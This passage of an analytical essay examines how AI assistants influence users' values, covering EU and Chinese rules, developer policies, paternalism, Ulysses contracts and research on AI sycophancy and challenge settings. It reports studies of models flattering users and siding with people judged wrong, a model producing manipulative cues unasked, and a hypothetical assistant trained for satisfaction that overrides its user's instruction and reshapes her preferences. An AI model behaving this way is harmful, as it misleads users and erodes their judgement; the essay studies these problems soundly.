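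These rules may apply to addictive design as well as misleading buttons. In July 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. It is less clear that the Act covers a private conversation with an assistant, because it regulates services that carry or host other people's content.

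The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover more of the market. The Commission presented it on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's existing law on unfair commercial practices. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) noted that two weeks later it was still a proposal with no timetable for adoption. The Act would ban manipulative interfaces, and authorities could act on a breach of its new digital rules without showing that the practice was likely to distort consumers' decisions.

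Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point to two clarifications that could help a lonely user. Under the proposal, personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable regardless of age or health, and continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. An assistant that made the woman feel guilty for logging off might therefore break the new rules. Its arguments about housing probably wouldn't, unless somebody had a commercial interest in them.

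The proposal's rules for AI shopping agents combine user choice with a fixed limit. When someone first uses such an agent, she must choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria she sets (such as those above a certain price), or none. She can change this choice at any time. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest, the agent must tell her and get her confirmation, even if she chose to confirm none. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) calls this the sharpest clause in the article on agents. A similar rule for persuasion might let a user permit forceful argument in general but require the assistant to ask first whenever its maker stood to profit from changing her mind.

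China's rules for human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have barred providers from designing such services to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or make them dependent. It would also have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The AI Act would prohibit a companion app designed for these purposes only on evidence of likely significant harm, whereas the Chinese draft addressed the design goal itself.

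### What developers let users change

AI companies set narrower limits in the documents that describe how their models should behave. These limits apply to ordinary, legal conversations and separate what users can adjust from what they cannot.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets users ask for blunt or harsh feedback, or for crude language. They can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal troubles, provided there are no signs that they are at risk. Claude may argue one side or write a persuasive essay when asked. This does not count as lying under the constitution, because Claude is not sincerely asserting the claims. A user could therefore set up a fierce debate about rent control, knowing that Claude would argue only one side.

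The constitution also tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they cannot direct it to manipulate users against those users' interests through false urgency, threats or emotional exploitation. The position is less clear when a user asks to be manipulated. Manipulating a willing user is not on the constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions, which mostly concern catastrophic harm, so Claude would have to use judgement in applying the general rule.

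OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. In the versions published in late 2025, most guidance on tone was in the most flexible category, so a user could get harsher criticism by asking for it. The assistant was neutral by default but could present a particular point of view on request. It was not allowed to steer users towards an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Presenting a one-sided case on request is compatible with this rule because the user has chosen the agenda herself.

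In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people and put it among the rules that nobody can override. The section discourages behavior that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they regard it as a companion. The woman could not waive this rule by saying she preferred the assistant to her friends.

Both companies give users considerable control over tone and over which side the assistant argues, but much less over whether it may exploit them. Published rules show what a company intends, but its models may not always comply. Akbulut and colleagues found that Google's model could produce manipulative cues even when nobody had asked for them. A company can also change its rules at any time.

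### The dispute over paternalism

The main argument for protections that users cannot waive is that companies that profit from influence would otherwise have a strong incentive to put a waiver in their standard terms, and most people would accept it as they accept privacy notices. The protection would then mainly cover people who read the terms carefully, who may need it least. Manipulation also undermines the judgement a person would need to decide whether to permit it. A fixed limit does not depend on the user's consent, so it avoids part of the regress of consent.

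A person also cannot waive protections on behalf of others. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers harm to other people. If a man agrees to let an assistant influence his values and it manipulates him into cutting off his children, his consent does not extend to them.

Critics can object that such limits treat adults as unable to run their own lives. People pay trainers to shout at them and ask friends to shame them out of bad habits. A smoker who has failed to quit five times might sensibly decide that guilt is worth trying. He knows the method, chose the goal, and would suffer most of the harm if it went wrong. A company that won't let its AI try this is putting its judgement above his. In Ashton and Franklin's terms, cigarettes are a guilty pleasure for him, and a rule meant to protect his autonomy could leave him stuck with a preference he has long wanted to lose.

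One reply is that the limit restrains the company and leaves the smoker free to seek help elsewhere. Seana Shiffrin made a related argument about grossly unfair contracts in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). A court may refuse to enforce such a contract because it won't help the stronger party exploit the weaker one, rather than to protect the weaker party from her own choices. This argument is stronger when the company gains from the manipulation than in the smoker's case, since an assistant that shames him at his request isn't obviously exploiting him.

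The harm requirement also helps defend the AI Act against the charge of paternalism, because it leaves the smoker a good deal of room, as the Commission's example of the therapeutic chatbot shows. Developers' rules against manipulation have no such threshold, so the charge applies more strongly to them. The smoker could switch to another assistant, but that helps him little if all the good ones have similar rules. Developers could reasonably reply that their models talk to millions of people and cannot reliably tell a determined smoker from someone in a crisis who wants to be punished. This justifies caution, especially with guilt and shame, but the justification weakens as models get better at telling such users apart.

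Legislators have a similar disagreement over the Digital Fairness Act. The Commission wants to let people turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objected that this places all the responsibility on users when the apps' design undermines their choice, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Her Social Democratic group wants these features to stay off until a user explicitly consents. Both positions leave the final decision to the user and differ only on the default. A protective default is much easier than a ban to defend against charges of paternalism, because someone who wants endless scrolling can still have it.

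A ban that users cannot lift is therefore easiest to justify for influence that exploits a weakness for somebody else's benefit or is likely to cause serious harm. Users have little to lose from such a ban, and if they could lift it, companies would have a strong motive to persuade them to do so. Harsh methods that users choose for their own purposes are better kept off by default, with a deliberate step to turn them on and an easy way to turn them off.

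It is harder to decide whether users should be able to waive limits on AI companionship. A lonely user may know that an affectionate assistant could make her dependent and still prefer its company to none. She gets something she values and the provider gets a loyal customer, so her purposes and the provider's are difficult to separate. It may also be impossible to tell in advance whether she will be among the users who are harmed.

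## Ulysses contracts with an AI assistant

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, block their ears with wax and sail on however much he begs. In a Ulysses contract, someone likewise gives an instruction that she means to hold against her own later wishes. The woman in the example has told her assistant not to use her loneliness to persuade her. She might add that it should ignore her if she tries to lift this ban late at night.

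The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defines binding oneself as making one decision to increase the chance of carrying out another later. The first decision has to start a process in the outside world, so a private resolution does not count, however firm. It also has to be easier than resisting the temptation unaided later. For Ulysses, ordering his crew to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens was easier than resisting their song would have been.

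Elster returned to the subject in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he distinguished several ways people bind themselves. They can remove an option, make it more burdensome, keep away from whatever tempts them, or force themselves to wait. Waiting works well against anger and other passions that tend to fade on their own. An AI assistant could use any of these methods by refusing a request, asking for a written explanation first, avoiding a subject, or waiting until the next day to act.

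### Alice and the fast food

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would defeat the purpose of her first instruction, which she gave for exactly this situation.

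Carroll and colleagues then change the story so that the developers have trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of its influence, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the request.

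The second version shows how an assistant differs from Ulysses's crew, who had no part in the Sirens' song and couldn't hear it through the wax. An assistant talks to Alice every day and may have caused the change of mind that releases it from its promise. A contract with it gives her little protection if its training rewards it for getting her to cancel. Holding it to her original preferences forever isn't a general solution either, since Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock in preferences that were bad to begin with.

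### Terms the user has to set

Alice's instruction is too vague for an assistant to follow well. She would have to settle at least five things.

One part of a Ulysses contract is the trigger, the event that brings it into force. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to refuse any request for unhealthy food. That trigger would stop the assistant from ordering a cake for her nephew's birthday. "Takeaway meals for me after nine in the evening" would cause fewer arguments. Triggers are harder to write when the contract concerns influence over values. If the woman told her assistant to enforce the ban whenever she seemed lonely, it would have to judge her mood, and she could hardly check its judgment. A time of day is a cruder trigger, but she and the assistant can both tell when it has arrived.

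Alice also has to decide how strongly the assistant should bind her. It could remind her of her instruction, ask her to confirm, delay the order or refuse it. Even a refusal binds her loosely, because she can open a delivery app herself. It would bind her more tightly if the assistant controlled her bank card. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) adapts a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser for limiting how far a contract may go. A patient could state the most restraint she is willing to undergo, and staff would have to abandon the contract if enforcing it required more. Alice could likewise accept refusals but forbid the assistant to block her card.

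The waiting period is the time between Alice's request to cancel and when the cancellation takes effect. She could let herself tighten the rule at once but loosen it only after the wait. An hour might be enough for a rule about takeaways, while a rule about religion might need longer.

Release conditions end the contract immediately, for example if a doctor tells Alice to put on weight or she is stranded at an airport that sells only burgers. She should also set an end date. John Stuart Mill argued that the state should not enforce agreements that permanently give up a person's liberty, such as selling oneself into slavery, and Standing and Lawlor accept this. They want patients to review their contracts often and to be able to revoke them whenever they are well.

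Finally, Alice could name a trusted person who can release her. Standing and Lawlor imagine a modern Ulysses on a self-steering ship, held by restraints that only a controller on shore can open. Alice might give this job to her sister, who knows things about her life that the assistant doesn't. But the sister would learn about some private requests, and relatives are not always a safeguard. In a British survey of psychiatric patients, one person who rejected self-binding had a "very controlling" family and was afraid of what might happen. The contract would be safer if the sister could lift restrictions but not add any, and if Alice could replace her whenever it is not in dispute.

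A better version of Alice's contract might read: "For the next six months, don't order takeaways for me after nine. If I ask to cancel this rule, wait 24 hours and ask me again. Drop it at once if my doctor or my sister tells you to."

### Savings accounts and phone limits

Economists have tested whether people want to bind themselves and whether it works. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) reports the best-known trial, which Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin ran with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a new account that locked a client's savings until she reached a date or savings goal she had picked herself. The bank would release the money early only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and it required documents as proof.

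Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Women who were more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones were especially likely to do so, which suggests they knew their own weakness. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. This is a large effect, given that more than 70% of the group offered the account had turned it down.

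*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, studied phone use, a habit closer to the use of an AI assistant. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Some could also set daily time limits for particular apps, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. This group received no payment for using the limits, but over 12 weeks it spent about 22 fewer minutes a day than the control group on social media, web browsers and YouTube, a reduction of roughly 16%. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the paper estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

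These trials are good evidence that some people want to be held to a plan and that fairly mild restrictions can change what they do. A one-day delay is easy to build into an assistant. But both trials dealt with behavior that is easy to measure, saving money and using a phone, and with users who had a stable goal they kept failing to meet. Neither tested whether people can usefully bind themselves against a change in what they want. Most of the bank's clients also declined to be bound, which is a reason not to make such contracts the default.

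### Directives in psychiatry

Psychiatry offers a closer precedent, because there the contract may override a patient's own decision about what should happen to her. A self-binding directive lets her ask, while she is well, for treatment that she expects to refuse when she is ill. Standing and Lawlor defend directives for people who have relapsed before and whose illness comes and goes, as bipolar disorder does. They concentrate on the period just before a relapse, which they call spiralling. The patient's judgement is already slipping, but she may still pass the usual test of competence, and doctors must then normally accept her refusal. Standing and Lawlor give four arguments for following her earlier instruction instead:

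- Competence comes in degrees. A patient may be competent enough to refuse treatment and still be less competent than she was when she wrote the directive. Doctors could compare the two occasions, or demand a higher standard before letting her overturn a careful plan.
- The directive protects what she cares about most, such as her relationships and principles. When her decisions conflict, doctors should ask which fits better with what gives her life meaning.
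- The interference is temporary. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can shout a warning, a bystander may hold him back until he knows about the damage. After that he is free to cross. In the same way, a patient who has recovered may change her directive or tear it up.
- Ignoring the directive can wrong her too. Standing and Lawlor believe that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it. But a doctor has a duty of care, and the patient wrote her directive because she foresaw that she would depend on him, so his failure to act may be a form of neglect.

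They intend these arguments to work together, and admit that any one of them might be too weak alone.

Many patients seem to agree with the conclusion. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents diagnosed with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought it a good idea for staff to respect a patient's advance plan even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 13% were undecided and 10% were against. The response rate was only 5.61%, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, so support among all patients may well be lower.

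The researchers examined written explanations from 565 respondents, 463 of whom supported directives. Of these supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking, and far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. Most described a definite switch from one state to another. This fits poorly with Standing and Lawlor's argument from degrees of competence, and Gergel and colleagues count it as evidence against such models. Of the 65 who rejected directives, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. One enjoyed being manic, felt productive and did not regard it as a destructive part of the illness. Others worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document.

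*Ulysses looks back* describes a patient's use of a directive, in what Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) believe is the first such case report. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, wrote that she needed to be in hospital when "psychotically manic" and listed the warning signs, which included spending heavily and inviting strangers into her life. When she later became manic, she rejected the document and argued that she had written it while depressed. Her objection was plausible because her doctors had interrupted the drafting over her low mood, but the document recorded that she had recovered before finishing it. She was detained under the Mental Health Act, and almost a year later she said that staff had been right to follow the plan she wrote when well.

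Jessica's case shows how persuasive a request for release can sound. But one case can't show how often directives turn out well, and the researchers chose hers partly because it captured the experience clearly. At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica during the crisis, and only two of them used her document to plan her treatment. An AI assistant might avoid this problem because it could consult its instructions every time.

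Self-binding directives have no specific legal backing in England and Wales. The Netherlands has had a law on them since 2008, updated in 2020, that lets patients consent in advance to compulsory care. Few have done so, and services rarely provide compulsory care on that basis. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), an early assessment of the Dutch rules, warned that too much legal detail could work against the patients the law was meant to empower. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with Dutch patients and professionals. The risks it identified include the difficulty of deciding when to activate a directive and patients' disappointment when professionals don't follow it. An AI company would face both problems, and a contract with as many safeguards as a psychiatric directive would probably attract even fewer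 users.

Willingness to be bound also depends on trust in whoever enforces the agreement. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the Bipolar UK survey, found more interest in self-binding among people who trusted mental health services. A user has at least as much reason to ask whether she trusts the company behind her AI assistant, because the company may earn more if she breaks her own rule.

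### Relapse and improvement

The psychiatric analogy works well for some contracts with an AI. Alice has probably ordered fast food late at night many times and regretted it by morning. She knows the signs of a craving and roughly how long it lasts. Standing and Lawlor would require similar experience of patients, letting them write a directive only after a set number of relapses and only for a treatment that has already helped them.

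Someone who wants to protect her values from change usually has no such history. The woman might fear that years of conversation will weaken her concern for tenants, but she has never lost it before, so she can't say what that would be like. She also can't assume that the loss would be an illness, because new values may be better than the old ones. A man who grew up despising immigrants could tell his assistant never to let him soften, and then make friends with immigrant neighbours. If the assistant then kept reminding him of his former principles, it would be working against a change for the better.

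Recovery also gives psychiatry a check that is missing with an AI assistant. Jessica returned to a state that she and her doctors recognised as healthy, and could then judge what they had done. A person whose values have changed may never return to her old ones. If she approves of the change, she is judging it by her new standards, as Alice did after her assistant talked her out of worrying. The contract has a similar weakness, because the assistant may already have influenced her by the time she writes it.

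One part of Standing and Lawlor's account does apply to AI assistants. They describe two ways a patient called Jack might try to get out of his directive. In the first, he makes an appointment with his psychiatrist and explains that he has changed his mind. In the second, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped taking his medication, and he insists to the psychiatrist that he is fine. The appointment is much better evidence of a real change of mind. An assistant could similarly give more weight to a cancellation the user makes in the settings when she is calm than to one she demands in the middle of a conversation.

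This test isn't perfect, since people often discover they disagree with a rule only when it gets in their way. The man who has befriended his neighbours may not think of his old instruction until the assistant repeats it. Regular reviews would help by letting the user reconsider when no immediate decision depends on the rule.

### A thirty-day wait

Suppose the woman has told her assistant not to influence her on religion. If she asks to lift this rule, it must wait 30 days and then ask whether she still wants the change. One day she quarrels with her vicar and, furious, tells the assistant to argue her out of her faith. Four days later she and the vicar have made up, and she is embarrassed to have asked. The wait has kept the assistant, which may well argue better than anyone she knows, from trying to change her mind while she was angry.

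Suppose she makes the same request on the same day for a different reason. She has had doubts for two years and has talked them over with friends. Her church has asked her to become a churchwarden and needs an answer by 20 June. Before she commits, she wants to hear the strongest case against belief. Her request is sensible, but the assistant can't help her until 3 July.

| Waiting period | After the quarrel | Before the decision about churchwarden |
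|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant argues with her while she is angry | She has 17 days to consider the arguments |
| 7 days | She drops the request | She has 10 days |
| 30 days | She drops the request | The arguments come 13 days too late |

A week would have protected her from the quarrel just as well and left her time to think about the job. A waiting period only needs to outlast the mood it guards against, and extra time mostly delays requests she would still make afterwards. A month is therefore too long for anger, although it may be far too short for grief or infatuation. Users could start with a short wait and lengthen it if they regret what they asked for.

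She could also write a release condition for decisions with a deadline, or let a friend from church end the wait early. She could still read a book by an atheist during the wait, since the rule restricts only the assistant. The assistant would have to avoid the subject until the wait was over. Otherwise it could pressure her for 30 days, and if she still stood by her request at the end, that would be evidence only of steady pressure.

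### The Anchoring Problem

The wait treats her two requests alike because the assistant never asks why she made them. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers AI advisers that would ask. These advisers work from the user's own values instead of a preset creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. Each builds a model of the user as she is and another of the person she would like to be, and gives the advice that seems most likely to bring her closer to being that person.

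The difficulty comes when she disowns that ideal. In Lang's example, a user's host on a trip offers her a meat dish. The adviser believes she is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to give up meat again, and answers accordingly. She replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. The adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she says she values now. Lang calls this choice the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that drops anchor may miss a real change in her, and one that chases the horizon may help her make excuses.

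He sees three possible explanations for what she said. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the beginning. She may have changed. Or she may still believe in vegetarianism but deny it because she wants the meat, which is a form of weakness of will. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" a change, but someone fooling herself could say either.

Even a philosopher might struggle to tell a real change in values from reluctance to live by them. Lang discusses a committed utilitarian whose adviser tells him to give away his spare income. The utilitarian decides that utilitarianism asks too much and adopts a milder view. He may have learned something about what he believes, or he may just not want to give up the money. Lang is suspicious of any move from "I can't bear to live by this" to "this is too demanding", because living up to one's values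 often feels unbearable at the time.

For such cases, Lang borrows from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who holds that a person in this kind of conflict has two outlooks that can't be combined. The person endorses the dominant one when deliberating but is still moved by the subordinate one. Lang thinks an adviser should normally support the dominant outlook, but not always, because the subordinate one is sometimes a better value that the person has only begun to understand. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and feels guilty when he lies to protect him. An adviser that held Huck to his considered judgement would have told him to give Jim up.

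### Reasoning with the user

Lang calls his solution co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user work out together what has happened. The adviser might ask the utilitarian whether he ever really held the theory, what he felt when it suggested giving the money away, and whether he had met demands that once seemed too hard. The more sudden, sweeping and unexplained the change, the more explanation the adviser expects from him. He has to give reasons for thinking his values have changed, but he need not prove the new ones are correct. The adviser must also be able to explain its doubts.

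If he says he feels that he has betrayed himself, this suggests weakness of will, while a sense of distance from the old value suggests a real change. Neither answer is conclusive, as Huck's guilt shows. When the evidence is unclear, the adviser doesn't change its models until it learns more.

This would probably handle the woman's two requests well. A few questions would reveal the quarrel behind one and the two years of doubt behind the other, and the assistant could shorten the wait for the second. But co-reasoning favours people who can explain themselves. Someone who has changed for reasons she can't put into words may fail to convince the adviser, which will then keep advising her by values she has left behind. Lang says that the adviser never vetoes or coerces, and he acknowledges that the proposal needs further work for users with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussion.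 The proposal is purely philosophical, and he reports no trial with real users.

Lang considers the objection that an adviser built around a user's values would make a bad person worse, for example by strengthening the resolve of someone who favours forced sterilisation. He replies that developers could exclude the most repugnant values, and that close questioning should tend to weaken bad values. The second reply is optimistic, since some people become more committed to a view by defending it. He also responds to the worry that users would isolate themselves with their own opinions, saying that a good adviser would often send them to meet other people. He accepts that the adviser's advice is not evidence of what is right, because it tells a user only what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be.

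The objection about interference is more serious for anyone considering a Ulysses contract. People tend to give machines too much credit, so a user who hears from her AI adviser that she is "really" a vegetarian may believe it and become one. Lang agrees that the danger is greatest for people who are isolated, impressionable or constantly consulting their adviser. He proposes letting users choose how strongly it may influence them, with a cautious default that limits it to facts stated as neutrally as possible. This is also a form of prior consent, and he concedes that users may struggle to predict how their adviser will behave.

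The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, replying to Lang in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), argues that the two sides of such a conversation are unequal even if the same rules of argument apply to both. An adviser with a perfect memory can tell a user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that what she says today is an outlier. The adviser may be wrong, but she will find it hard to resist. Queloz also fears that whoever controls the adviser could use this advantage to manipulate her.

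Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts the description but sees nothing wrong with the result. He argues that she ought to take the same evidence seriously if it came from 30 friends and relatives or from her own diary. He says the adviser he proposes would take in information only from its user, which leaves outsiders little opportunity for manipulation. He admits that it would be hard to verify that a company had built it this way.

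His comparison with friends is partly fair, and a reminder of what she used to think could be very useful after a quarrel. But any sincere change of mind looks like an outlier at first. If the woman has been a believer for 30 years, her first serious doubt will depart from her record as much as a fit of temper would. Friends can also disagree with one another, and some will have watched her change. An assistant that enforces a Ulysses contract should therefore show her the record and question her about it, but if she still wants to cancel when the waiting period ends, it should let her.

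## Settings for how much an AI challenges its user

A challenge setting lets a user decide in advance how often, how strongly and on which subjects an assistant disputes her views. A Ulysses contract suits someone who can name the request she wants refused, whereas a challenge setting suits the many people with a vaguer worry that their assistant agrees with them too easily. An assistant can raise an objection without trying to win the argument, so letting it challenge her is not quite the same as letting it persuade her.

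### Five controls in one

A single "challenge" slider would combine at least five things that users may want to set separately. They could choose how often the assistant disagrees with them, how bluntly it does so, and which subjects are off limits. They could also choose how strong a case it makes, from a passing doubt to the best counterargument it can find, and whether it points out when their conduct conflicts with values they have told it about.

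Suppose the woman in the example inherits a flat. The tenant has paid £1,000 a month for six years, always on time, and similar flats nearby now let for £1,200. She asks the assistant whether it would be fair to raise the rent to £1,200 in one go.

| Challenge | The assistant's reply |
|---|---|
| Low | "Yes, that's what similar flats cost. I can help you word the notice." |
| Medium | "It's the going rate, but it might drive out a reliable tenant. If the flat then stood empty for a month, you'd lose £1,200, which is six months of the increase. You could phase it in." |
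| High | "I don't think so. Your tenant would have to find another £2,400 a year. You've often told me that landlords shouldn't price out good tenants, and this could do exactly that. What would you think of another landlord who did it?" |

The high-setting reply makes a stronger case and reminds her of her own principles, but she might want only one of these. All three replies are polite, and she might want the medium one in much ruder words.

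### Tone and disagreement

The main chatbots offer many controls, but these mostly affect tone. Since 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to choose a personality such as Friendly, Candid or Cynical, and to turn its warmth and enthusiasm up or down. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all accept standing instructions about how to reply, and all can draw on earlier conversations. None of these controls is specifically for disagreement, so a user who wants more of it has to write an instruction such as "Give me the best argument against whatever I propose."

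A model's tone can be a poor guide to whether it has changed its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 responses from 14 models to users who had disputed an answer. The models validated the user in 85% of responses and kept to their original claim in 65%, so they often did both.

A setting can also change an AI's tone more than its conclusions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models debated in small committees, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the argument they were answering, depending on the committee. Under hostile instructions, 10% to 19% did. The models' positions changed far less. These models were talking to each other, but someone who picks a cynical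 personality for her chatbot may likewise get one that sounds more critical and reaches the same conclusions.

### What agreement does to people

Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it agrees with its users or flatters them too much. The best-known experiments on the effects of sycophancy come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how common it is and found that, on average, 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

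They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The table compares those who got a sycophantic AI with those who did not.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
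|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | Up 62% | Up 43% | Up 25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | Down 28% | Down 21% | Down 10% |

For the real disputes, these changes amount to about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale, after a single conversation.

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, but the tone made no significant difference to either outcome. A user who turns down her assistant's warmth to get honest advice may therefore be changing the wrong setting.

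In an earlier version of the paper, published under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view, which might explain the effect. If so, an assistant could usefully challenge its user without being hostile, for example by asking how the quarrel looked to the other person.

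Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object that this research compares one kind of AI with another, so it can't show how using AI differs from not using it. They are right, although anyone choosing a challenge setting is also choosing between kinds of AI, which is roughly the comparison that Cheng and colleagues made. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then some chatted with an AI and others did not, before they all made their decisions.

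The AI was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning, bringing those who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic moderated people's views less, but it still did not push them further apart than having no AI did.

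Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's information outweighed its flattery, which is plausible because the AI also improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. An agreeable assistant may therefore still give people reasons to reconsider. But few people have settled convictions about how to split an investment, as they might about a quarrel with a sister. Too much agreement is probably most dangerous when the assistant has only the user's account of events.

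Prolonged use may have other drawbacks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. All three AIs had identical instructions on tone, so the comparison isolates the effect of how they responded to people's views.

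By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. They were more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. This gives a user who wants to avoid becoming overconfident some reason to choose a challenging AI over a neutral one.

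### Trials of AI devil's advocates

The evidence that people benefit from an AI that argues back is weaker. When Jiang and colleagues had people debate an opposing chatbot, participants' opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale. This was not significantly more than the 0.75 points for people who only read an opposing statement.

This result would disappoint a campaigner, but a devil's advocate doesn't need to change anyone's mind. A person who hears the best case against her opinion may keep the opinion but understand it better, and may learn how confident she should be. A measure of opinion change would miss these benefits, so the experiment doesn't show that the debates were useless.

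Users can also react badly to being challenged. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt less understood by the challenging AI than by the sycophantic one, found it less helpful, felt worse after talking to it and were less inclined to act on its advice. Honest advice does little for someone who ignores it because she feels misunderstood. The assistant may do better to show that it understands her position before it disagrees, which it can do because tone can be adjusted separately from substance.

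### What users choose

When people can try several styles of AI, many choose one that agrees with them. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with the unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. Those who did were more likely than others to say that the sycophantic AI understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

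Ratings follow a similar pattern. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its replies about 9% higher for quality and were more willing to use it again. The user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an assistant's ordinary behaviour with an objective persona and two sycophantic ones. On a five-point scale, people gave the objective persona 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. The ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from either sycophantic persona. If that holds more widely, people who never change the settings are already getting replies that feel much like flattery.

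People don't seem to want unlimited agreement, however. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users rated the more sycophantic version of their AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, with weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as people like. This fits the other results fairly well, since Ibrahim and colleagues offered alternatives that agreed less than usual, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann offered one that agreed more.

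None of these studies asked people to choose a lasting setting. Someone may prefer an agreeable chat today and still want an assistant that questions her over the next year. A company that wants to know its users' long-term preferences should ask about them, as well as recording which replies users like.

### When the people who need challenge turn it off

The people who would gain most from a challenge setting may turn it off. Disagreement is most useful to people who are confident and wrong, but they have the least reason to think they need it. The woman with the flat might happily let the assistant question her about politics for months, then switch off reminders of her own principles in the week she wants to raise the rent.

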